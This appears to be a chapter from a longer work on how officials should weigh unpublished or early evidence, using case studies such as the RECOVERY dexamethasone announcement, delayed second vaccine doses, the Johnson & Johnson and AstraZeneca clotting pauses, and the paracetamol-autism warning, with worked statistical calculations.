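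The press release contained a mistake that made the result look less certain than it was, and a statistician could have found it without further data. For ventilated patients, it gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.88 and a p-value of 0.0003. Those figures are inconsistent, because a p-value that small implies a narrower interval. The preprint gave 0.51 to 0.82, which is consistent with the p-value. The first interval has the width of a 99% interval, so someone had probably mislabelled it.

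### Why the announcement was credible

Twelve days before the announcement, two leading journals had retracted papers based on Surgisphere's data. The American surgeon and writer Atul Gawande wrote on Twitter that it was "unacceptable to tout study results by press release without releasing the paper". Others also complained about "science by press release".

RECOVERY differed from Surgisphere's study in ways that outsiders could see on the day. Its protocol was public, and 176 NHS organisations had enrolled the patients, so thousands of doctors knew that the trial existed. A computer system assigned the treatments and concealed the next assignment, so doctors could not steer healthier patients towards the drug. Patients and staff knew who was taking dexamethasone, which can bias judgements about whether someone feels better but has little effect on a count of deaths. The comparison also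 included about 1,500 deaths, far too many for a few errors to change the result.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by checking results repeatedly and stopping when a drug happens to look good. The steering committee that decided when to stop recruiting for RECOVERY could not see how the treatments compared. It calculated that about 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would be enough to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, and it closed recruitment when the dexamethasone group passed 2,000.

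Only an independent data monitoring committee saw the results as they came in. Its members described their work in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022). They met every two weeks at first. Two statisticians programmed the analyses separately and compared their answers before each meeting. The committee would not consider recommending that the trial stop early for benefit unless the reduction in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 times its standard error. If a drug does nothing, chance produces a difference of at least 3 standard errors, in either direction, in about one trial in 370, and a difference of at least 3.5 in about one in 2,000.

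On 28 May the committee saw a 14% reduction in deaths (p = 0.0098) and what looked like significant harm to patients who did not need oxygen. It decided that follow-up should be complete before the researchers saw the results or announced anything. This delayed wider use of a treatment that was saving lives in the trial, but an early announcement might have led doctors to give the drug to the wrong patients. With fuller data the apparent harm shrank, and the July paper's estimate for this group was compatible with anything from a 9% reduction in deaths to a 55% increase.

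The committee had also withstood pressure from the MHRA. Before the committee advised RECOVERY to keep testing hydroxychloroquine after the Surgisphere paper, the MHRA told the trial's organisers to stop recruiting to that drug immediately and asked to see the death figures. The committee refused to share them, and the MHRA let recruitment continue.

Some criticism of the announcement was still fair. John Fletcher, the *BMJ* editor who screened the preprint, told Mahase in a second *Covid-19* report that the headline came from the subgroup with the largest benefit, and that the trial's registry entry had not specified this subgroup. He also noted that 1,807 patients were still in hospital after 28 days, so nobody knew whether they would survive. Horby and colleagues say they planned the subgroup analysis in advance, which can be true even if the registry did not mention it. The result for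 all patients also supported the drug. Carl Heneghan, who had wanted trials before mask rules, thought the evidence was strong enough to offer dexamethasone to the right patients in intensive care.

Thomas Lumley, a statistician in New Zealand, agreed with Gawande in principle but doubted that the researchers had a better choice. In StatsChat's *Dexamethasone and COVID* (2020), he argued that the news would have leaked anyway, because hospitals had to be told why they were no longer assigning patients to the drug. He suggested publishing the monitoring committee's report with a warning that the figures would change slightly. That would have answered most of the complaints on 16 June, because the main thing outsiders lacked was a table of deaths.

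### What waiting would have cost

Other health bodies saw the same announcement and waited for different things. Wüstner and colleagues' account gives the dates.

| Who recommended the drug | What they waited for | Date in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK chief medical officer | The announcement | 16 June |
| US guideline panel | The preprint | 25 June |
| German specialist societies | The journal paper | 21 July |
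| WHO | A pooled analysis of seven trials | 2 September |

Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated how many deaths the UK prevented by acting first. About 6,980 Covid-19 patients entered UK hospitals in the month after the announcement. The researchers assumed that 83% of these patients could safely take dexamethasone and that 76% of those needed oxygen or a ventilator. On these assumptions, the drug would have prevented about 260 deaths, which they cautiously report as "at least 200".

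This figure assumes that no patient received a steroid before 16 June and that every eligible patient did afterwards. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, measured actual steroid use in 237 hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of patients on oxygen were already receiving steroids. In their model, the share jumps from 29% to 49% at the announcement. Using this 20-point rise instead of the 83-point rise that Knowlson and Torgerson assumed gives an estimate of about 60 extra deaths prevented in the first month.

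On that basis, waiting six days for the preprint would have led to about 12 additional deaths, or about 50 on the original assumptions. These numbers are small because few people were in hospital with Covid-19 that June. At the peak in January 2021, UK hospitals were admitting more than 4,000 Covid-19 patients a day, compared with about 230 in June, and the same delay would have led to roughly 17 times as many additional deaths.

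Dexamethasone itself carried little risk. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it would kill one in 100 patients if it did not work. Knowlson and Torgerson used reductions of 12.3 deaths per 100 ventilated patients and 4.2 per 100 on oxygen alone. With those figures, giving the drug is justified if the probability that it works is above about 8% for the first group and 19% for the second. After a well-run trial of this size, the probability was far above both. For patients on neither ventilation nor oxygen, there was no benefit to weigh against the risk, so urgency could not justify giving them the drug.

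Doctors took months to follow the advice fully. The share of patients on oxygen who received steroids reached 75–80% in January 2021. Närhi and colleagues found that older patients were less likely to receive steroids, even after allowing for how ill they were. Among patients with moderate or severe Covid-19, 70% of those aged 80 or over received a steroid, compared with 87% of those under 50. Doctors also gave steroids to 15% of patients with no record of needing oxygen, the group in which the trial had found possible harm. Närhi and colleagues cite a model's estimate that steroids could save about 12,000 lives in the UK between July and December 2020, but the real number depended on how many eligible patients received them.

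Knowlson and Torgerson also argued that faster recruitment would have saved far more lives than faster publication. RECOVERY enrolled about 15% of eligible patients, with hospitals ranging from 3% to 80%. They calculated that if the trial had enrolled 50%, it could have reported on 9 April and saved 2,880 lives by mid-July. In *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025) subtract the 260 lives already saved, which leaves at least 2,620 more that could have been saved. They conclude that two extra research nurses per hospital would have been good value.

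Both papers leave out the time needed for follow-up. The trial measured deaths within 28 days and enrolled its first patient on 19 March, so nobody could have completed follow-up by 9 April. A realistic date for results would have been late April or early May, after many of the spring's patients had left hospital or died. Faster recruitment would still have helped, but less than the papers estimate.

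Announcing the result also had a drawback that neither paper takes into account. At least three other steroid trials stopped early because their organisers no longer thought it ethical to withhold the drug. Stopping was probably right, but it left less independent data to check RECOVERY's finding against. Announcing a result should therefore require stronger evidence if it would end competing trials.

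### Delaying second vaccine doses

On 30 December 2020 the UK changed its vaccination schedule to protect more people quickly. It had been giving the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for three weeks, with second doses due 21 days after the first, and had just authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government, recommended giving first doses to as many high-risk people as possible and allowing up to 12 weeks before the second dose of either vaccine.

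Officials had different evidence for each vaccine. Pfizer had published its main trial, with about 43,000 participants, on 10 December. Two doses were 95% effective at preventing symptomatic Covid-19. Between the doses, there were 39 cases in the vaccinated group and 82 in the placebo group, which gives an effectiveness of 52%. But that period includes the first days after the first dose, before the vaccine could work. The JCVI counted only cases from day 15 to day 21 and calculated an effectiveness of 89%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 52% to 97%.

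The regulator had trial data on the AstraZeneca vaccine that outsiders had not seen. The data suggested that one dose was 73% effective from three weeks after the injection and that a longer gap might improve the response to the second dose. Some participants had waited up to 12 weeks for their second dose, so officials had direct evidence about the new schedule for this vaccine. The UK published the headline figures, but the full analysis did not appear until a preprint came out at the beginning of February.

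A calculation shows why the JCVI favoured first doses. With 100 doses of the Pfizer vaccine, 50 people can have two doses each. At 95% efficacy, that is equivalent to fully protecting 47.5 people. Giving 100 people one dose each does better if a single dose is more than 47.5% effective. Even the 52% figure, which understates the effect of one dose, is above that.

Pfizer correctly objected that it had no data showing that protection from one dose lasted beyond 21 days, because nearly all participants had received their second dose by about then. But the lack of data was not evidence that protection would disappear on day 22, and protection from other vaccines rarely fades that fast. The schedule could also work despite a large fall in protection. If one dose were 89% effective for three weeks and 35% effective for the next nine, the average would be 48.5%, still just above break-even.

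The calculation leaves out two other objections. Some scientists feared that large numbers of partly protected people would help resistant variants to spread, and nobody could reliably estimate the probability of that. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, complained about the treatment of people whose second appointments were cancelled. These people were mostly over 80 or worked in health and care, and they lost some protection so that others could gain more.

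Waiting for more evidence would have put lives at risk. A more infectious variant, later called Alpha, was spreading, and by mid-January the UK was recording more than 1,000 Covid-19 deaths a day. A trial comparing three-week and 12-week gaps between doses would have taken months, by which time the vaccine shortage would have eased. Authorities elsewhere were more cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration called such changes premature in early January, and WHO's advisers accepted a gap of up to six weeks in exceptional circumstances.

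Later evidence mostly supported the UK's decision to lengthen the gap between doses. In the AstraZeneca preprint, one dose was an estimated 76% effective between three weeks and three months after the injection. In a study of 175 people over 80, those who waited 12 weeks for their second Pfizer dose had peak antibody levels 3.5 times as high as those who waited three. In a 2023 modelling study, Natsuko Imai and colleagues estimated that the longer gap prevented about 58,000 hospital admissions and 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well each dose worked.

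The JCVI's 89% proved too optimistic outside the trial. In English data published in July 2021, one dose of either vaccine was about 49% effective against symptomatic illness from Alpha and 31% effective against Delta, the variant that replaced it. The Alpha figure is barely above break-even and the Delta figure is well below it, although one dose protected much better against severe illness. The government had already shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks in May, as Delta spread, for people over 50 and others at high risk. It could correct the schedule within weeks because it kept measuring effectiveness.

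### Provincetown and the change of mask advice

In May 2021 the CDC told fully vaccinated Americans that they could stop wearing masks in most places. On 27 July it asked them to wear masks again in indoor public places wherever the virus was spreading quickly. Its director, Rochelle Walensky, said new data showed that vaccinated people who caught the Delta variant could carry as much virus as unvaccinated people and might infect others. The CDC did not publish the data that day. The *Washington Post* obtained an internal CDC presentation two days later, and the CDC released its main report on 30 July.

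The report described an outbreak in Provincetown, a seaside resort in Massachusetts, after crowded events in early July. Investigators identified 469 cases among state residents, of whom 346 (74%) were fully vaccinated. Five people went to hospital, four of them vaccinated, and nobody died. Tests of the virus from 133 patients found Delta in about 90%.

The 74% figure alarmed many people, but it is weak evidence of how well the vaccines worked, because the investigators did not know what share of the people at the events were vaccinated. The table shows the vaccine effectiveness that the same cases would imply under three assumptions about that share.

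| Share of people at the events who were vaccinated | Risk of infection for vaccinated people compared with others |
|---|---|
| 69%, the share of eligible people in Massachusetts | 26% higher |
| 90% | 69% lower |
| 95% | 85% lower |

The visitors may well have been vaccinated at a higher rate than the state as a whole. Vaccinated people may also have been more or less likely to get tested than unvaccinated people. The CDC warned in its report that the data could not support conclusions about vaccine effectiveness.

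The evidence on transmission came from laboratory tests that copy the virus's genetic material until a machine can detect it. Samples with more of this material need fewer rounds of copying. The median was about 22.8 rounds for 127 vaccinated patients and 21.5 for 84 others, similar enough to suggest that some vaccinated people could be infectious. But the tests also detect fragments of dead virus, and one sample cannot show how long someone stays infectious. The report had no data on how often vaccinated patients infected anyone else.

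Even if vaccinated and unvaccinated people were equally infectious once infected, vaccination could still reduce the spread by preventing infections. If it prevented 60% of them, a vaccinated person would pass on the virus only 40% as often as an unvaccinated one. Many readers confused the claim that infected vaccinated people can carry similar amounts of virus to infected unvaccinated people with the claim that vaccinated people spread the disease just as much.

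A later study by David Eyre and colleagues used English contact-tracing records and found that people with Delta who had received two Pfizer doses were about half as likely to infect their contacts as unvaccinated people. Two AstraZeneca doses reduced the likelihood by about a quarter, and much of both vaccines' effect faded within three months. The amount of virus in the samples explained less than a quarter of the reduction. The CDC was right that vaccinated people could spread Delta, but it relied on the amount of virus in samples, which missed most of the vaccines' effect on transmission.

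Like the mask advice of 2020, the new advice needed only modest evidence, because it made sense as long as vaccinated people sometimes passed on the virus. Cases were rising fast, which was a reason not to wait for a transmission study. The CDC had much less reason to announce the advice three days before the data. A three-day delay would have done little harm, and the CDC could have avoided even that by releasing a one-page summary on 27 July with the case counts, the test results and the report's warnings.

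### Minimum conditions for an unpublished report

Officials who act on an unpublished report should require four things before they rely on it:

- **The design.** They need to know who was studied, what the comparison was and whether the researchers had chosen the main outcome in advance.
- **The main numbers.** These include the size of each group, the number of deaths or other events in each, and the uncertainty around the result.
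- **An independent reader.** Someone who does not gain from the result should have examined the data themselves, and officials should be able to name that person or committee.
- **A release date.** The authors should say when they will publish the full account.

The three decisions met these conditions to different degrees.

| | Dexamethasone | Second vaccine doses | CDC mask advice |
|---|---|---|---|
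| Design | Public protocol | Published for Pfizer, partly published for AstraZeneca | Not described on the day |
| Main numbers | Rate ratios but no deaths | Published for Pfizer, headline figures for AstraZeneca | Not given on the day |
| Independent reader | Data monitoring committee | Regulator and JCVI | None named |
| Full account | Preprint after 6 days | AstraZeneca preprint after about 5 weeks | Report after 3 days |

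Even when doctors trust the researchers, they cannot judge from a probability of benefit alone, however high, whether a drug is worth its side effects or its price. On 19 November 2020, investigators from another large trial, REMAP-CAP, announced that the drug tocilizumab had a 99.75% probability of being better than no treatment of its type. The press release gave neither the size of the benefit nor the outcome that improved. RECOVERY was testing the same drug and had already enrolled 1,858 patients. Sandercock and colleagues recommended that it keep recruiting, partly because the press release lacked these details. The final results, from 4,116 patients, confirmed that the drug reduced deaths and showed that it also helped patients already taking dexamethasone.

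An independent reader can also help when the data have to stay confidential. In October 2020 Regeneron told RECOVERY that a safety board had paused part of another trial of its antibody treatment because of possible harm to the sickest patients. The regulator, the MHRA, wanted RECOVERY's death figures for the treatment. Instead, the heads of the two trials' monitoring committees spoke privately, and RECOVERY's committee recommended continuing. The MHRA eventually accepted this after learning the number of deaths in both groups combined, which did not reveal whether the drug was working. The trial continued to completion and found that the treatment helped patients who had not yet produced their own antibodies, including the sickest.

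Similar arrangements could work for secret evidence outside medicine, such as the unpublished report that apparently led to the 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5. The reader has to be independent of both the people who wrote the evidence and the people making the decision. An agency that produces the data, interprets them and issues the advice has no such reader, even if its scientists are careful.

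Officials should sometimes act even when a condition is missing. If a report describes a plausible and serious danger but gives no numbers, they can take a cheap measure that expires on a stated date and demand the numbers in the meantime. If the release date passes without the numbers or a good explanation, officials should consider the claim less likely and let the measure lapse unless other evidence supports it. Before taking a measure that is expensive or hard to undo, they should normally require all four conditions to be met. A few days are usually enough to write a table of results and show the data to an outside statistician.

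Researchers sometimes fear that a journal will not publish their results if they release them early. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules most leading medical journals follow, says that early release should not prevent publication when the information is critical to public health.

No major health agency appears to have adopted these four conditions as a rule, but some governments have adopted parts of them. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation expects departments to publish the data behind figures that ministers quote, if possible at the same time. After a critical review in 2022, the CDC promised to release its findings faster. A US executive order of May 2025 goes further by requiring federal agencies to publish the data and analyses behind influential scientific information they use, unless the law forbids it. But it sets no deadline for results that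 an agency acts on before publication, so an agency could comply and still change its guidance before publishing the evidence, as the CDC did in July 2021.

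## Judging early reports of harm

A harm signal is a set of early reports suggesting that a product may cause harm. The reports usually describe individual patients, so they normally count as very weak evidence. Even so, on 13 April 2021 US officials recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder in about 6.8 million doses. Six cases could be strong evidence or none at all, depending on how many would have occurred without the vaccine.

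### Observed and expected cases

The background rate is how often an event occurs in people not exposed to the suspected cause. Investigators multiply this rate by the number of people exposed and by the length of the risk window, the period after exposure in which they count cases. The result is the number of cases to expect if the product is harmless. For example, if 2 million people take a drug and a disease normally affects three people in a million each year, the expected number in a one-month window is 2 × 3 × 1/12, or 0.5 cases.

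Chance will sometimes produce more cases than that. If cases are rare and independent and the expected number is E, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k cases:

e^(−E) × E^k / k!

The chance of three or more is one minus the chances of zero, one and two. With 0.5 cases expected, it is 1.4%.

The comparison works best for a specific and unusual event. Heart attacks are so common that a few dozen extra ones among millions of people would go unnoticed, while three cases of a very rare disease would stand out. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so a count of reports usually understates the true number. But once a suspected side effect is in the news, doctors look harder for it and report more. The comparison also requires a background rate, which most suspected harms from AI models lack.

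### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

The six American patients, one of whom had died, were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. Each had cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (CVST), a clot in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

The day after the pause began, a CDC official compared these cases with the background rate of CVST, which published estimates put at 0.5 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year (Shimabukuro, 2021, *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*). Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses over 41 days, so he assumed an average follow-up of half that time, or 5.6% of a year. At a rate of 1 per 100,000 a year, the expected number of cases among these women is 1,402,712 × 0.00001 × 0.056, or 0.79.

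The table adds the Poisson probabilities and repeats the calculation for all 6.86 million doses.

| CVST cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected in women aged 20–50 | Chance of six or more | Expected in all recipients | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1 in 270,000 | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 1 in 5,900 | 3.9 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 1 in 720 | 5.8 | 52% |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 1 in 180 | 7.7 | 78% |

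Six cases would be surprising among younger women at any of these rates, but among all recipients only at the lowest. The comparison with younger women is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials chose that group after learning that all the patients were younger women. Choosing a group to fit known cases can make chance cases look like a cluster.

The low platelet counts help avoid this problem, because European doctors had already reported CVST with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Shimabukuro's background rate covered all types of CVST, but Hovi, Palmu and colleagues (2023) later measured the rate for this combination in *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*. They searched the health records of all 5.5 million people in Finland and found 0.18 cases per million people every 28 days before vaccination. At that rate, the expected number among all American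 recipients of the vaccine, whatever their age or sex, is 0.9. The chance of six or more cases is about 1 in 2,800, and still only about 1 in 95 if the true rate were twice as high.

Under-reporting makes the signal stronger. Americans had received 182.6 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Even at the lowest background rate, about 50 cases of CVST should have occurred by coincidence within three weeks of those doses. The national reporting system had received reports of only three, all with normal platelets. It was evidently missing most cases, so the true number after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was probably higher than the six reported. News from Europe may have made doctors more likely to report clots after this vaccine than after the others. But the Johnson & Johnson vaccine accounted for only 3.6% of all doses and all six of the cases with low platelets, and extra vigilance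 is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A separate CDC system, which checks the medical records of a fixed group of patients, had found no cases after about 113,000 doses. This was not reassuring, because at the reported rate of 0.87 cases per million doses, one would expect only 0.1 cases from that many doses.

There was also biological evidence. Doctors tested five of the six women for antibodies that cause a similar reaction to heparin, a common blood thinner, and all five tested positive. The Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines also both use a modified adenovirus. Together these facts made it likely that the vaccine was the cause, which a small Poisson probability cannot establish alone.

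### What the pause found

Officials paused the vaccine both to protect people who had not yet had it and to warn doctors against the usual treatment for clots. That treatment is heparin, which Schuchat and Marks (2021) said in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* could be dangerous for these patients. Four of the six women had received it. Officials could have alerted doctors without a pause, though fewer of them might have noticed.

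The CDC's vaccine committee, ACIP, met on 14 April and decided to wait for more data (Healio, *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine*, 2021). By the time it met again on 23 April, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had confirmed 15 cases of clots with low platelets in 7.98 million doses, and three patients had died (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, 2021). Thirteen of the 15 patients were women under 50. The rate in that group was 7 per million doses, compared with 0.9 per million among older women.

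The committee also saw estimates of what a million doses would do over the following month.

| Per million doses | Women aged 18–49 | Women aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| Covid-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |
| Cases of clots with low platelets | 7 | 1 |

The CDC's vaccine advisory committee voted 10–4 to resume Johnson & Johnson vaccinations for all adults, with a new warning about clots in women under 50. The four opponents wanted a stronger warning. The pause had lasted ten days.

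If one in five of these clotting cases is fatal, as among the first 15, a million doses given to women under 50 would kill one or two of them and save six. But these estimates compare the vaccine with no vaccine, and a 35-year-old who could get the Pfizer vaccine that week would have lost almost nothing by choosing Pfizer instead. The stronger argument for keeping the vaccine available to younger adults was that some of them would otherwise go unvaccinated. Health departments used it for homeless and housebound people because it needed only one dose and an ordinary refrigerator. In the CDC's model, limiting it to people over 50 would have avoided 24 clotting cases in six months but led to between 532 and 1,178 more COVID-19 deaths.

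By December 2021 the US had recorded nine deaths from the disorder, and other vaccines were plentiful. The committee then advised people to choose those instead.

### Whether the pause put people off

The CDC's model implies that Americans were receiving about 108,000 doses of this vaccine a day before the pause. The ten-day pause therefore postponed about 1.1 million doses and avoided roughly three clotting cases, perhaps one of them fatal. Any effect of the pause on people's willingness to take other vaccines could easily have been larger.

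The pause damaged the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's reputation. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people willing to take it fell from 49% to 19%. Vaccination as a whole also slowed. Advisory Board (2021) reported that daily doses fell 13% within a week, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million. But most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their doses, so vaccination would have slowed somewhat even without the pause.

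Surveys suggest that the pause had little effect on attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines in general:

- Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy among US adults, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety.
- The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no evidence of an effect on people's intentions.
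- Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off. This is an imperfect measure, because the share rises automatically as willing people get vaccinated and leave the group.

*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler 2022), by an economics student at Stanford, estimated very different effects: 11 million fewer people vaccinated by mid-June because of the pause, and as many as 500 extra deaths. The estimate depends on a model of how vaccination would have continued without the pause. If that model left out the approaching shortage of people willing to be vaccinated, the estimate would include a decline that had other causes.

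The surveys make an effect of that size unlikely, but they record what people say they will do, so a smaller effect is still possible. Even a tenth of Kohler's figure would be 50 deaths, far more than the pause prevented by withholding the vaccine for ten days. In that case, the pause was worthwhile only if the warning and the advice on heparin saved many more lives than the delay did.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

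European regulators had faced the same kind of signal a month earlier. By 10 March 2021 about 5 million people in the European Economic Area had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, and doctors had reported 30 cases of clots, mostly in veins. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) correctly said that this was no more than in the general population. If one adult in 1,000 has a clot in a vein each year, about 190 of those 5 million people would have one within any two weeks. But the comparison counted a rare and dangerous kind of clot together with many ordinary ones, so it could not have shown the increase in the dangerous kind.

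Over the next week, governments acted on the reports anyway. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later, EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reported 18 cases of blood clots in the brain (CVST) and seven of clots in many blood vessels at once, among about 20 million people vaccinated in the European Economic Area and the UK. The agency called a link possible but unproven and said that the benefits outweighed the risks. In April, EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) reported a possible link after a review of 62 cases of CVST and 24 of clots in abdominal veins, 18 of them fatal. The agency still held that the benefits outweighed the risks.

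It is easy to get the risk window wrong when comparing reports with background rates. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* cites 169 reports of CVST among 34 million recipients by early April, or 5 per million, and suggests that this may be normal because the background rate is 2 to 16 per million a year. But the reports covered only the weeks after vaccination. Over four weeks, the background rate is 0.15 to 1.2 per million, so the reports were at least four times as frequent as expected.

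Most countries resumed using the vaccine within about a week of the EMA's first statement, but on different terms. Finland, for example, restarted on 29 March only for people aged 65 and over. Denmark and Norway never resumed. The UK did not suspend the vaccine, though on 7 April its advisers recommended offering people under 30 a different one.

These decisions differed partly because the same risk of clots has to be compared with a different benefit in each place. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre calculated the benefits and harms for the UK over 16 weeks.

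| Per 100,000 people vaccinated | Intensive care admissions prevented, low infection rate | Intensive care admissions prevented, high infection rate | Serious clotting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Aged 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

The vaccine is clearly worthwhile for people in their sixties at either infection rate, but for people in their twenties the balance of benefits and risks depends on the rate. The EMA later published a similar comparison using European infection rates from September 2020, March 2021 and January 2021.

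Denmark had few infections, had already vaccinated many of its oldest people and could get other vaccines, so it lost little by stopping. South Africa had far less choice of vaccines. It decided in February not to use AstraZeneca's, then paused Johnson & Johnson's when the US did. The pause delayed its vaccination programme by two weeks at the start of a major wave of infections, according to PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* A false alarm would have done much more harm there, so under the threshold formula South Africa needed stronger evidence than Denmark.

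The suspensions had no measurable effect on vaccination in Europe. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused and later resumed using the vaccine with nine that never paused. Pausing was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine (p = 0.86). That p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about six points to a rise of about five. People in the nine other countries also heard about the suspensions, which could have hidden some of the effect. The study is good evidence that vaccination did not collapse, but it does not rule out a moderate fall.

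### Repeated looks at the data

Safety officials check incoming reports every week or even every day, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose they raise an alarm whenever the data would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the product were harmless. With one check, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. In 1969, the British statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how this risk grows when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data.

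| Number of equally spaced checks | Risk of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If the checks continue forever, a false alarm is certain sooner or later.

Sequential monitoring limits the total risk of a false alarm from repeated checks of the data. Officials decide in advance how long they will monitor the product and how high that risk can be, then calculate how strict each check must be to stay within the limit. They can make every check equally strict, or make the early ones stricter because early data are the most erratic.

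The CDC used this method for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, as Nicola Klein and colleagues described in *JAMA* in 2021. The researchers planned weekly checks over two years and wanted a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5% for each outcome. They therefore raised an alarm only when the p-value at a single check was below 0.0048, about a tenth of the usual 0.05 threshold.

One can apply the same limit to the six Johnson & Johnson cases, although the CDC did not do so. Among women aged 20 to 50, the signal passes at the three lower background rates in the earlier table but narrowly fails at the highest, where the probability is 0.56%. Among all recipients, it passes easily with the Finnish rate for CVST with low platelets. The alarm is therefore unlikely to have resulted from frequent checking.

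A stricter limit also delays the detection of real harms. With 0.79 cases expected, three cases would trigger an alarm at the 5% level, but the 0.48% limit requires five. When a harm is severe and officials can pause the product with little disruption, they may reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid waiting for two more cases.

The limit covers repeated checks of one outcome, but officials usually watch many. Klein and colleagues monitored 23. If each outcome has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, a vaccine that causes none of them still has a 69% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Officials could make the limit stricter again, but then they would miss more real harms. After an alarm, it is usually better to read the patients' records and look for the same pattern in separate data before deciding whether to restrict the product.

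### Paracetamol and autism

On 22 September 2025 President Trump and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned that taking paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US and best known there as Tylenol) during pregnancy may cause autism. Trump repeatedly told pregnant women not to take it. The same day, the FDA began changing the drug's label and sent doctors a much more cautious letter. The agency said that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies contradicted the link. It asked doctors to consider limiting the drug's use for routine low fevers.

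Counting cases could not have shown whether taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism. About half of pregnant women take the drug, and about one in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis. With 3.6 million US births a year, about 58,000 of the children born each year would be exposed to paracetamol in the womb and later diagnosed with autism even if the drug were harmless. The diagnosis also comes years after the exposure, so there is no short period in which to look for extra cases.

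Researchers have to compare children whose mothers took acetaminophen during pregnancy with children whose mothers did not, and many of these studies found more autism in the exposed group. Silvia Alemany and colleagues (2021) pooled data on about 74,000 children from six European groups and found 19% higher odds of autism symptoms or diagnosis among exposed children. In a 2020 study of 996 births in Boston, Yuelong Ji and colleagues measured the drug in umbilical cord blood. Children with levels in the top third had 3.6 times the odds of autism of children in the bottom third. However, cord blood shows only what the mother took shortly before birth. An August 2025 review, on which the Trump administration relied, found a positive association in 27 of 46 studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and similar conditions.

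The number of positive studies is not very informative if most share the same bias. For example, pregnant women take paracetamol for fever, infection, migraine and other pain. These conditions could themselves affect the baby, or they could be more common in women who carry genes linked to autism. Either would produce an association between paracetamol and autism even if the drug did not cause autism.

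Comparing siblings removes part of this bias, because they have the same mother and share much of their genetic and family background. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues did this in *JAMA* in 2024, using records of nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden. In the whole population, autism was 5% more common in exposed children after adjustment for other differences. Among siblings whose mother had used the drug in one pregnancy but not the other, autism was 2% less common in the exposed children, with a margin of error from 7% less to 4% more.

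This is the best evidence against the warning, but the Swedish records probably missed many exposed children. They showed paracetamol use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, far below the usual estimate of about half. If the drug really raised the risk by 19%, and 46% of the children recorded as unexposed had been exposed, the study would have found an increase of about 9%, which its sibling results rule out. But that share could be higher among the siblings, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy is likely to take it in another. If it were 80%, the study would have found an increase of about 3%, which the results do not quite rule out.

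Other regulators did not follow the US. The UK's MHRA said on the day of the announcement that there was no evidence that paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism. The EMA said the next day that it saw no reason to change its advice, which was to use the drug when needed, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. The WHO said the evidence for a link was inconclusive. These bodies disagreed more sharply with the President than with the FDA, whose letter was fairly close to the EMA's advice and also called paracetamol the safest over-the-counter choice in pregnancy.

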